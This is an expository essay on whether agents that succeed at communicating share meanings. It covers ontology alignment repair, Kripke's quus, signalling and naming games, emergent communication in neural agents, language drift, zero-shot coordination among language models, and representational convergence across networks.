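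mOeX's *Research*, an overview by Euzenat's group of its work up to 2024, describes a later change called strengthening. After a successful round, an agent replaces the correspondence it used with a more specific one that still covers the object. This raised F1 to as much as 0.99. The group also found that agents could start with no alignments at all and do as well as those that started with random ones, provided they risked adding a correspondence when none was useful.

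### What an ideal reasoner would learn

In *Agent Ontology Alignment Repair through Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, van den Berg, Atencia and Euzenat (2020) compare the game's agents with ideal reasoners, which draw every conclusion that follows from what they know and believe. They use dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how announcements change knowledge and belief. In their model, each agent knows its own ontology but only believes the alignment. When Q says that the object is small, P rules out every possibility in which it isn't. An operator only makes some possibilities more plausible, without ruling out the others.

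Let z(s) be the logical description of a game state s, and let α(s) be the state that the operator α produces from s. Let δ(α) be the logical update corresponding to α, including Q's announcement.

| Property | Definition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| correct | z(s) updated by δ(α) ⊨ z(α(s)) | all operators except *add* |
| redundant | z(s) updated by the announcement alone ⊨ z(α(s)) | none for both agents, four for one agent |
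| complete | z(α(s)) ⊨ z(s) updated by δ(α) | none |

*Add* is incorrect because it moves up exactly one level. Suppose the faulty correspondence linked Q:Small to P's class of small black objects, and the object is small and white. *Add* then links Q:Small to P:Black, although P already knows the object isn't black. *Addjoin* avoids this mistake by moving up until it reaches a class that contains the object.

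*Delete*, *replace* and *addjoin* are redundant for P. P knows that the triangle is white and is told that it is small, so it can infer that not all small things are black. Q still needs these operators because it doesn't know how P classified the triangle. *Refine* is redundant for Q rather than P.

P also learns that Q counts this triangle as small, but the game's agents don't store that fact, so all the operators are incomplete. Van den Berg and colleagues note that the operators may be complete if only the alignment counts, and that agents can reach 100% success without being fully correct or complete. For example, the *add* operator can introduce a correspondence that its agents could have known to be false, yet these agents still stop failing.

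### Designing a stricter test

Depending on the experiment, success means reaching the end of a dialogue, keeping to its rules, or avoiding a contradiction about an object. Agents can do all three while misunderstanding each other. *Establishing Shared Query Understanding in an Open Multi-Agent System* (Kondylidis, Tiddi and ten Teije, 2023) sets conditions under which performing a task well does reflect understanding. In its example, a doctoral student wants a database agent to find senior researchers, meaning people who have served on a programme committee. The student gives examples from their own research group, each pairing a person who fits with one who doesn't.

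The task must be one that neither side can do alone. The student can find all the researchers but knows which are senior only in their own group. The database agent doesn't know what the student is looking for. Only the student sees the scores, because the database agent could otherwise use them to find the right people by trial and error, without understanding the examples. Kondylidis and colleagues also score the whole list of results, so a list of 80 people would lose recall if 120 fit the description. Scoring the whole list would have exposed the error about reviewers, but it requires somebody who knows the right answer.

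### What a run of successes proves

Even a strict test covers only the cases that occur. Suppose external reviewers matter in 1% of the messages between A and B, that every such message causes a visible failure, and that messages are independent of each other. The probability that 100 exchanges pass without a failure is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a difference in meaning causes a visible failure in a share p of exchanges, the probability that it stays hidden through n exchanges is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, more than a third of pairs of agents with such a difference would see no failure in their first 100 exchanges. Two agents would need 299 exchanges to have a 95% chance of discovering it.

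A perfect record is still evidence. If we first thought it equally likely that the agents differed in this way or had no difference at all, 100 successes would lower the probability of a difference from 50% to

0.37 / (0.37 + 1) ≈ 27%

After 300 successes it would be about 5%.

The calculation is optimistic because many failures go unnoticed. If somebody notices only one in four, p falls to 0.0025. The chance of seeing no failures in 100 exchanges is then 78%, and the agents need about 1,200 exchanges to have a 95% chance of discovering the difference. If nobody notices missing thank-you notes, the difference will stay hidden however many notes are due. Messages on the same subject also tend to arrive together. If all the messages about external reviewers fall in the month when reviews are due, 100 successful exchanges in another month provide no evidence about them.

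Rare failures also took a long time to appear in the Alignment Repair Game. When Euzenat ran the 2014 version with six agents, about 97% of rounds succeeded, but the last failure in each of the ten runs came between rounds 11,352 and 16,957. As the agents corrected their alignments, fewer combinations of agents and objects could fail, so random selection took longer to produce one.

Euzenat suggests that agents choose objects that test untried correspondences. A could pick one person from each subclass of Reviewer and ask B whether that person is a reviewer. Asking about Lee, an external reviewer, would expose the difference. This works only if A's ontology already has a class for external reviewers, since A would otherwise have no particular reason to ask about Lee.

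### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke described the limiting case, in which every exchange so far fits two meanings equally well. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he imagines someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic replies that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" the person has always meant another function, quus:

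x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

All the person's past answers fit both functions. The person might reply that they learned a general method, such as counting two heaps of marbles together. But they have applied the word "count" to only a limited number of cases too, so the sceptic can reinterpret it in the same way. They might instead say they were always disposed to answer 125. Kripke objects that people are also disposed to make mistakes, so a disposition determines what someone would say, not what they ought to say. People also have no disposition to give the correct sum of numbers too large for anyone to add.

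Quine's linguist had only behaviour as evidence, but Kripke's sceptic also allows evidence from the speaker's mind and still finds no fact that settles what the speaker means. The 0.99¹⁰⁰ calculation doesn't help here, because the probability of a failure is zero until one of the numbers being added reaches 57.

Software can have a version of the same problem. Suppose A adds normally, but B stores each total in eight bits, so its totals start again from 0 after 255. Both get 150 for 100 + 50, but for 200 + 100, A gets 300 and B gets 44. Agents have an advantage over Kripke's speaker here, because anyone who reads B's code can find the difference. This would not satisfy the sceptic, because A's computer is also finite and will eventually run out of memory or break down. We can call its output at that point an error only if we know what its designer meant by "+".

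Kripke proposes, and attributes to Wittgenstein, the view that we can say someone means addition if their answers agree with those of their community. On this view, success in use justifies saying that two speakers share a meaning, but there is no further fact for it to prove.

### Whether an unused difference matters

Pragmatist philosophers reply more simply that a difference in meaning is not worth worrying about if it never affects what anyone does. If A and B only ask each other whether the conference has at least 50 reviewers, the 40 outside experts make no difference. Atencia and Schorlemmer make the related argument that a word's meaning depends on the interaction in which agents use it.

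*Replicator-Interactor in Experimental Cultural Knowledge Evolution* (Euzenat, 2019) compares an agent's knowledge to genes and its behaviour to the body that genes help to produce. The environment acts on the behaviour, so it affects the knowledge only indirectly. Two ontologies that produce the same behaviour are under the same pressure, and nothing in the game will make them more alike. In a later experiment that mOeX describes, agents learned their own ontologies from examples and adapted them when their decisions differed. Over time they disagreed less often and their knowledge usually became more accurate, but they did not necessarily end up with the same ontology.

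The pragmatist reply seems right for a fixed set of tasks, but new tasks change which differences affect action. Charles Sanders Peirce, who founded pragmatism, allowed for this in 1878 by tying differences in meaning to possible differences in practice, not only to those that have already occurred. A waiter who confuses the words for a pint and a half pint follows every rule for taking orders, but will charge the wrong price once he also writes the bill.

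Giving agents more tasks does not automatically make their concepts more similar. mOeX reports that agents with limited memory could specialise in some tasks or learn to agree with each other, but apparently could not do both as well as possible. An agent that specialises may therefore have a good record on its own tasks but be a poor partner on another agent's tasks.

The history of thank-you notes is weak evidence that A and B can safely share a list of people with access to confidential submissions.

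## Codes that agents invent together

The agents in the Alignment Repair Game started with ontologies and learned to link them. Other agents start with meaningless signals and have to invent a code. They inherit no conflicting definitions, but each pair can invent a different code, and a pair can succeed without having anything like human concepts.

### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest game of this kind in *Convention* (1969). Skyrms (2008), in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, sets it out as follows:

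1. Chance picks one of several states.
2. The sender sees the state and sends a signal.
3. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act.
4. Each state has exactly one right act. Both players get 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 if not.

Suppose A knows whether the committee has accepted a paper, asked for a revision or rejected it, and B has to send the author the matching letter. The three decisions are equally common, and A can send B signal 1, 2 or 3.

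| Decision | Perfect code: signal | Perfect code: letter | Partial pooling: signal | Partial pooling: letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accept | 1 | acceptance | 1 | acceptance or revision |
| revise | 2 | revision | 1 | acceptance or revision |
| reject | 3 | rejection | 2 or 3 | rejection |

Lewis called a perfect code a signalling system. There are six (3 × 2 × 1), because any one-to-one assignment of the three signals to the three decisions works equally well. A signal's meaning depends only on which code the players have settled on.

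In partial pooling, A uses signal 1 for two decisions and has two signals for the remaining one. If B answers signal 1 with each of the two letters half the time, the success rate is

(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) / 3 = 2/3

This is an equilibrium, meaning neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. B can't tell acceptances from revisions, and A gains nothing by using signal 2 for revisions, because B would then send a rejection.

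A code like this can also last in a population where agents copy successful strategies. Suppose half the senders use signal 2 for rejections and half use signal 3, and half the receivers answer signal 1 with an acceptance and half with a revision. If a new sender uses the perfect code from the table, the existing receivers respond correctly to its acceptance signal half the time, never to its revision signal, and always to its rejection signal. It succeeds (1/2 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/2 of the time, less often than the other senders, so its code dies out, even though two agents that both used it would never fail.

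In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms cites simulations by Kevin Zollman in which 4.7% of populations ended in partial pooling and the rest found a perfect code. When a small share of each generation (0.1% or 1%) switched to random strategies, every simulated population ended close to a perfect code. A little experimentation therefore seems enough to escape partial pooling.

### Two perfect codes

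A perfect code works only between agents that share it. Suppose A and B have settled on one perfect code, C and D have independently settled on another, and all six codes are equally likely. If A now signals to D, D responds correctly whenever the two codes use the same signal for the decision. Of the six codes that D might have, one agrees with A's on all three decisions, three agree on exactly one, and two agree on none. The average success rate is

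(1 × 3 + 3 × 1 + 2 × 0) / (6 × 3) = 1/3

D could do as well by guessing. With n decisions, the average is 1/n.

Agents play with their training partners in self-play and with other partners in cross-play. Both pairs score 1 in self-play but average 1/3 in cross-play.

### The naming game

Agents that keep changing partners can't settle on a private code for two. Luc Steels used this idea in the naming game, in which a population has to agree on names for objects. Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, studied a simplified version with Steels. All agents start without any words, and each game has the following steps:

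1. The experiment picks a speaker and a hearer at random.
2. The speaker chooses an object and says one of its words for it, or invents a word if it has none.
3. If the hearer also has that word for the object, the game succeeds, and both agents delete all their other words for it.
4. If not, the game fails, and the hearer adds the word to its list.

Suppose the speaker knows "bilo" and "taku" as names for a room, and the hearer knows "taku" and "sem". If the speaker says "taku", both keep only "taku". If it says "bilo", the hearer now knows three names.

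At first, pairs of agents invent words independently, so 1,000 agents produce about 500 different names for one object. The names then spread, but most games still fail. Eventually the agents' lists overlap enough that successes become common. After each success, the two agents delete the competing names from their lists, which makes further successes more likely, and the population switches quite suddenly to a single name.

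Baronchelli and colleagues prove that the agents always reach consensus eventually. From any situation, one agent could by chance speak twice to every other agent, using the same word each time. The hearer learns the word in the first game if it doesn't already know it, and after the second game both agents keep only that word. This sequence takes 2(N − 1) games in a population of N agents. If its probability is always at least p > 0, the chance of no consensus after k stretches of 2(N − 1) games is at most (1 − p)ᵏ, which approaches zero as k grows.

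The number of games needed to reach consensus grows roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of agents, so doubling the population requires about 2.8 times as many games, or 1.4 times as many per agent. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) adds that agents need to remember more words in larger populations, unless each agent talks to only a limited number of neighbours.

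Baronchelli and colleagues presented the approach as an alternative to ontologies written by designers, for example for robots exploring distant planets. But the game leaves out much of the difficulty. It excludes homonyms, and after a failure the speaker can point to the object, so the hearer knows exactly what the word names. Pointing at Lee would not settle what "reviewer" means, just as pointing at the rabbit did not settle the meaning for Quine's linguist. The naming game explains how agents can agree on names for things they already distinguish in the same way.

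### Does success show human-like concepts?

From about 2016, researchers trained neural networks to invent codes by rewarding them for success in a task. When such agents succeed, it is tempting to reason as follows:

1. The agents succeed much more often than they would by guessing.
2. They succeed because the receiver uses the sender's messages.
3. The messages help because both agents connect them with the same features of the situation.
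4. Those features are categories that people use, such as dogs or chairs.
5. So the agents have human-like concepts.

The score alone doesn't show that the receiver uses the messages. If 90% of papers are rejected, B can be right 90% of the time by always sending a rejection letter. Skyrms shows that populations can settle on such a strategy when one state is much more common than the others.

Messages can also appear informative when no agent uses them. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two conditions for communication. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. An agent shows positive listening if its behaviour changes when it receives a message instead of a blank one.

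They trained two agents on games in which each agent chose an action and a table of payoffs determined the rewards. The payoffs changed at random every round. Both agents saw all the payoffs and exchanged messages before acting. Lowe and colleagues measured how much a message m reveals about its sender's action a by their mutual information, which is 0 if the two are unrelated:

I(a; m) = Σ p(a, m) log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

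In games with two actions, this score was 0.202, and one agent appeared to be announcing its next move. But agents still scored 0.198 when Lowe and colleagues trained them with every message replaced by a random one before it arrived, so that no agent could learn from the messages. In 89% of games, changing the message had almost no effect on the other agent's choice. With eight actions, this was true of 99.9% of games.

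The apparent signals were a by-product of each agent using the same network layers to choose its action and its message. Its messages therefore reflected its planned action even without any training in communication. When Lowe and colleagues gave the two tasks separate networks, the score fell to 0.028. The receiver did not need the messages, because it could predict the other agent's action about as well from the payoffs.

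Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend changing the message and measuring what the receiver does. Removing messages is less reliable, because a neural network may fail on any unfamiliar input. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls even positive listening "a relatively weak demand". For example, B listens to A's request to thank all reviewers but still misunderstands it.

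If the messages improve the score, the agents must have coordinated signals and acts to some extent, so the premise that both agents connect the messages with the same features is partly right. But under partial pooling, the agents succeed twice as often as by guessing even though they have no signal that means "accept".

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, tested the remaining premise, that the shared features are human categories. They repeated an earlier experiment with photographs from 463 categories, such as beavers and bayonets. The sender saw two photographs from different categories, one marked as the target, and sent one of 100 symbols. The receiver saw the pair in random order and had to pick the target. In a harder version, the agents saw different photographs of the same categories, which should have encouraged them to use symbols for categories.

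Bouchacourt and Baroni then tested the trained agents on pairs of random noise patterns. The table shows how often the best agents from each version picked the right target. Guessing would score 50%.

| Training | Same photographs | Different photographs | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Noise patterns contain no recognizable objects, such as beavers or bayonets, so the agents must have been able to use some other property. For more than 99% of noise pairs, the sender changed its preferred symbol when the other pattern became the target. This suggests that a symbol worked more like "the darker one" than like "beaver", although the agents probably compared something more complex than darkness.

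Success on noise does not by itself prove that the agents lacked concepts, since people who know what a dog is could also tell two noise patterns apart. Bouchacourt and Baroni's additional evidence is that the agents' internal representations of two avocado photographs were dissimilar, while those of a cabin and a telephone were similar.

The result also depended on the training. *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) objects that such experiments usually take their images from a fixed, pre-trained vision network, so they can show how a code relates to that input but not how communication and perception shape each other. In *Interpretable agent communication from scratch* (2021), Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni trained the vision networks as part of the game and altered each agent's copy of an image separately, for example by cropping it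 or changing its colours. This made low-level comparisons between the copies unreliable, and agents trained this way no longer succeeded on noise.

Success therefore supports only the conclusion that the agents have coordinated well enough for the test inputs. To show that they use a human category, an experiment must include cases where that category and a simpler property would lead to different choices.

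### When English words drift

Agents that start with English may not keep its meanings. If training rewards only success in the task, A and B could swap "accepted" and "rejected" and still send every author the right letter. Researchers call such changes language drift.

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents on about 5,800 human negotiations over books, hats and balls, then rewarded them for getting good deals. When both agents kept learning, their language diverged from English. The researchers prevented this by letting only one agent learn while its partner kept imitating people.

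*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) turned translation into a communication game. One agent translated French into English, and another translated that English into German. Both had learned from human translations, but further training rewarded only the final German. The German improved, but the English drifted away from normal English. A penalty for unlikely English kept the sentences fluent, but fluent sentences can still have the wrong content. The best results came from also requiring the English to match a picture.

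Drift can be hard to notice even when agents use good English. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish changes in the form and meaning of sentences from changes in how the listener interprets them. When the listener's interpretation changes, the speaker's English may look normal to a person, but the listening agent has learned to respond to it differently than a person would. This difference would show up in tests with human partners but not in self-play.

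### Language models that have never met

Zero-shot coordination means succeeding in cross-play at the first attempt. Developers may agree in advance on a general method for training or instructing their agents, but not on a code. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models' zero-shot coordination on nine small games. They explained the test to the models and told them to aim for high scores with independent partners.

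In the game Cat & Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. They share these rewards:

- Bob's guess earns 10 points if it is right and costs 10 if it is wrong.
- Alice can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. This costs 5 points, which leaves 5 after a correct guess.
- Alice can signal for free by leaving a light on or off.
- Alice can end the game for 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess for 0.5.

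"On means cat" and "on means dog" would both earn 10 points every time, but Alice doesn't know which one Bob would choose. If p is the probability that he shares her convention and he always guesses, the light earns on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

This is more than 5 only if p is above 0.75. If Alice has no reason to expect one convention over the other, p is 0.5 and using the light earns her nothing on average, so she should remove the wall.

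Most of the models did not reason this way, and their cross-play scores were well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for cat and succeeded when paired with itself. GPT-5.2 took "on" to mean dog. Both models described their own choices as natural or usual. Grok 4.1 Fast turned the light on for both animals, so its signal carried no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the best strategy.

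Hayler and colleagues then told each model that its partner was an identical copy. This should have helped if the model had a stable idea of the natural convention. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5% of cases, down from 75%, and otherwise turned the light on whichever animal it saw.

Most of these models are about a year old, but newer ones are not clearly better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2.

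Language models can coordinate by using the ordinary meanings of words and symbols, which is difficult for agents that start without prior knowledge. In one game, using A for 1 and C for 2 worked as well as the reverse, but programs written by different models almost always chose A for 1 and C for 2. In Hint–Guess, where players need to work out how a hint relates to the possible answers, models did as well as people.

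The same meanings cause problems when they conflict with the best strategy. In another version of the letter game, the best code links A to 2 and C to 1. Some programs chose it and others kept to alphabetical order, so cross-play scores fell. In a game with levers, one lever gives 1.01 points, slightly more than the others, and a different one has a "big red arrow". Either lever would work if every agent chose it, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose the higher-scoring one.

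Hayler and colleagues gave all the agents the same short definition of coordination-friendly behaviour, which told them to avoid any signalling convention that they could replace with an equivalent one. With this instruction, models consistently removed the wall in Cat & Dog. Failure rates fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The instruction helped much less when models wrote programs instead of choosing moves as they played. It also made agents too cautious in games where they could have built a convention during play.

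The agents can use the definition to decide when not to rely on a shared vocabulary, but it doesn't give them one. A could do the equivalent of removing the wall by sending the 120 names with its request, which takes more effort but doesn't depend on what B means by "reviewer".

### Conventions in groups of language models

Language models can also build conventions by interacting repeatedly. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a version of the naming game. In each interaction, two agents each chose one letter from the same set of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions, but its instructions did not mention a group.

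Groups of all four models tested, three versions of Llama and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agreed on a single letter. Some letters won more often than others, even in models whose first choices showed no significant preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the cause in Llama 3.1 with a choice between Q and M:

1. With no history, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not significantly different from half.
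2. After a failure, it nearly always switched to its partner's letter, and this was equally true of both letters.
3. After two failures, the symmetry broke. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed both times, chose M next in 84.8% of cases. In the mirror-image situation, it chose Q in only 45.1%.

M then appeared in more successful interactions, so more agents repeated it. Testing a single agent without a history would have missed this bias.

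Flint Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the losing letter, to find out how many it took to change a group's convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter. Experiments with people had suggested about 25%.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that these conventions arose spontaneously. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful move as the best strategy. The models could therefore be reproducing material about such games from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that every model they asked assumed it had one partner. If agents had stuck to their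 first successful letter, as the models recommended, different pairs would have kept different letters and the group would have stayed divided.

Prior knowledge may well explain why agents repeat a successful choice, but not which letter wins or why a small minority can sometimes overturn it. The agents shared a habit of choosing the same letter, but the letters in this experiment didn't name anything, so neither side's evidence shows that the agents shared a meaning.

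In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), Flint, Aiello and colleagues repeated the game with pairs of ordinary words and much larger simulated groups. They recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate the groups. In GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63% in the smallest groups shown to 100% in the largest. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

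*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes that a shared behaviour counts as a norm only if similar groups could have settled on a different one. If the largest groups always settle on the same word, their use of it would not count as a norm by this test.

That predictability would help cross-play between groups built on the same model, since they would probably arrive at the same word separately. It would not help groups built on different models. When choosing between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents converged on "his", although individual agents had started with nearly identical preferences.

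## Learned concepts that no one has written down

Ontology matching assumes that each side can state its concepts. A's ontology could contain the axiom AcceptedPaper ⊑ Paper, which a matching program could read. A neural network holds what it has learned about papers in its activations, the numbers its units compute for each input, and nobody can simply read a definition off them. People often can't define their own concepts either. An experienced programme chair can tell fair reviews from unfair ones, but any rule the chair writes down will probably have exceptions. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch argued in the 1970s that people sort many things by resemblance to typical examples, not by definitions.

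With no terms to join, researchers use other things in place of a correspondence:

- a score for how far two systems treat the same inputs as similar
- a learned map that converts one network's activations into another's
- a direction in activation space, chosen so that activations lie further along it when a concept is present

### Comparing neighbours

A network represents an input as a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. We can't compare two networks' numbers directly, and the lists may have different lengths. But we can check whether the same inputs lie close together in both spaces. Let Nₖᴬ(i) be the k inputs closest to input i in network A. For n inputs, the mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is

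overlap = (1/nk) × Σᵢ |Nₖᴬ(i) ∩ Nₖᴮ(i)|

Suppose agents A and B are now neural networks, and we compare their two nearest neighbours for each of five words.

| Word | Nearest in A | Nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| author | reviewer, committee member | paper, reviewer | 1 |
| reviewer | committee member, author | review, committee member | 1 |
| committee member | reviewer, author | reviewer, review | 1 |
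| paper | review, author | author, review | 2 |
| review | paper, reviewer | reviewer, paper | 2 |

The overlap is 7/10, or 0.70. This is only 0.20 higher than the average for two unrelated networks, which is k/(n − 1), or 0.50 here. A mostly groups people with people, while B puts people near the things they produce.

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities of all pairs of inputs. It is stricter in one respect, because stretching some distances can lower CKA even if every input keeps the same neighbours. Both measures can include people by asking them which words or pictures seem most alike, without asking for definitions.

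### The argument for convergence

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. Their mathematical argument concerns an idealised world:

1. Pictures and sentences are different records of the same events.
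2. Some networks learn by judging whether two records occurred close together. The best solution makes the similarity of a and b equal, up to a constant, to log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))], which measures how much more often they occur together than by chance.
3. If each kind of record preserves all the information about the events, these probabilities are the same for pictures and sentences.
4. So networks trained on either kind arrive at the same similarities.

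They give three reasons why real networks might approach this result. Fewer representations work for many tasks at once than for only a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and networks tend to find simple solutions.

Premise 3 is the weakest. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and few sentences record everything in a photograph. They suggest that the amount of information that images and text share may limit convergence.

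Their experiments gave partial support. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also had more neighbours in common with vision models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. But the overlap reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this was poor agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

### Translating without a dictionary

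If two spaces have the same shape, it should be possible to find a map between them without knowing which points correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for text embeddings. Their program, vec2vec, learned from a million passages for each of two models, with no passage in common. Its training rewarded three properties:

- Translated vectors should be hard to distinguish from real vectors in the target space.
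- A vector translated there and back should return to its starting point.
- Two texts should be as similar after translation as before.

Jha and colleagues tested each translation by checking whether the closest of 8,192 real vectors to the translated one belonged to the same text. Some of the models had such similar designs that their vectors matched without translation. For the other 14 combinations of source and target, untranslated vectors almost never matched, but vec2vec found the right text 82% to 100% of the time. On medical records, which were unlike its training data, it succeeded only 1% to 60% of the time for the same combinations. With CLIP, a model trained on both pictures and text, the range was 0% to 72%.

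The method depends on irregularities in the data. If authors and reviewers had exactly the same pattern of similarities to everything else, a map that swapped them would fit just as well as the correct one. The there-and-back test can't rule out such a swap, and neither can the round-trip test in Janz and colleagues' draft. When Jha and colleagues kept the there-and-back test but removed the reward for preserving similarities, the success rate for one pair of models fell from 91% to zero.

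These results are good evidence that text models organise ordinary text in similar ways. They are weaker evidence for a universal representation, because the models had similar purposes and the translators learned from one collection of questions and Wikipedia text.

### Testing the hypothesis

Similarity scores can rise for reasons unrelated to learning. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two. CKA scores for unrelated networks are higher when their representations have more dimensions relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also often report the best score among all pairs of layers, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck.

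To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, and recomputed the best score many times. If τ is a score that shuffled data rarely exceed, the calibrated score is

max[(observed − τ) / (maximum − τ), 0]

With τ = 0.25, a raw score of 0.40 becomes (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.20. After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

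Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute the second half of this conclusion. They show that calibrating the best score over layers can remove the trend. When they compared fixed layers, either halfway through the networks or at the end, the trend in calibrated CKA with model size kept its direction. Whether networks also converge on distances is therefore still an open question.

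*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that CKA and neighbour overlap differ both in scale and in what they compare, so a difference between their results is hard to interpret. That study also measured the shortest network of links joining all the inputs, to test larger-scale structure. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language models joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so this measure mostly repeats neighbour overlap.

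The measured overlap also depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison of pictures and captions with far more candidates. With ten neighbours, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 candidates to 0.008 among 15 million. In a small set, both models may pick the only other car as the neighbour of a car, but in a large set the vision model may find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make. The overlap remained stable when the number of neighbours was set to 1% of the candidates.

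Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this fall to the larger set, where comparing ten neighbours tests finer distinctions. But two vision models, or two language models, kept much more of their agreement in the same test, so the fall also reflects a real difference between pictures and text. Koepke and colleagues found that, on another set of pictures with long captions, vision and language models largely agreed on broad categories but much less on the full ordering of similarities. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words.

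*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence that networks converge overwhelming, but notes that there is no consensus on what they converge to. The tests support convergence on broad categories more clearly than on one complete model of the world.

### What similarity reveals about meaning

Two language models may well agree with each other more closely than a language model agrees with a vision model. In Koepke and colleagues' test, six language models ranked the similarities within a category almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Agents built on different language models may therefore organise many everyday subjects in much the same way.

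This would not have prevented the error about reviewers. Both agents could put "reviewer" close to "committee member" and "review" and still apply the word to different groups of people. The measure compares only which inputs are close to each other. It doesn't test which things a word covers or which conclusions an agent draws, so a high score isn't enough to meet any of the standards of reference, inference or effect.

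Much of a raw similarity score between models can come from their shared design rather than from learned concepts. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models, which have learned no concepts, and 0.612 between trained ones. It also reports that trained models agreed mostly in the layers that process the input, and that this agreement didn't extend to the computations that lead to an answer.

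*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that researchers need to study how the whole system uses a representation in a task to establish what it is about. Similarity between two networks' representations is more useful for judging where translation might work. If the networks share almost no nearest neighbours on medical records, a map between them is likely to fail there.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

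People can sometimes learn a machine's concept without first finding a word for it. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this with AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself by playing and is stronger than any human player. They looked for concepts it has that people lack.

1. For a given position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and several weaker lines it had considered.
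2. They searched for a direction v in the network's activations that separated them. If z is the list of activations for a position, v · z should be higher along the preferred line than along the weaker ones. They also favoured directions that use few units. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the comparison.
3. They kept only teachable concepts. Another AI agent, without the concept, had to improve faster at such positions after seeing examples of it.
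4. They kept only concepts containing information that was present in AlphaZero's games but not in human games. To decide where to look, they compared 17,184 positions and found that AlphaZero's games varied in more independent ways than grandmasters' games in two late layers of the network.
5. They turned each remaining concept into chess puzzles and used them to teach four grandmasters, all current or former world champions in some form of chess.

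In one puzzle, White's queen and rook are well placed to attack the black king, and most players would capture a pawn or piece with the rook to continue the attack. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the immediate pressure on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but say that such labels oversimplify.

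The grandmasters first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's moves, then tried new puzzles that used the same concepts. They chose AlphaZero's moves more often after the teaching than before, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans. The study had only four participants and compared their results only before and after the teaching, so practice with this kind of puzzle could explain part of the gain.

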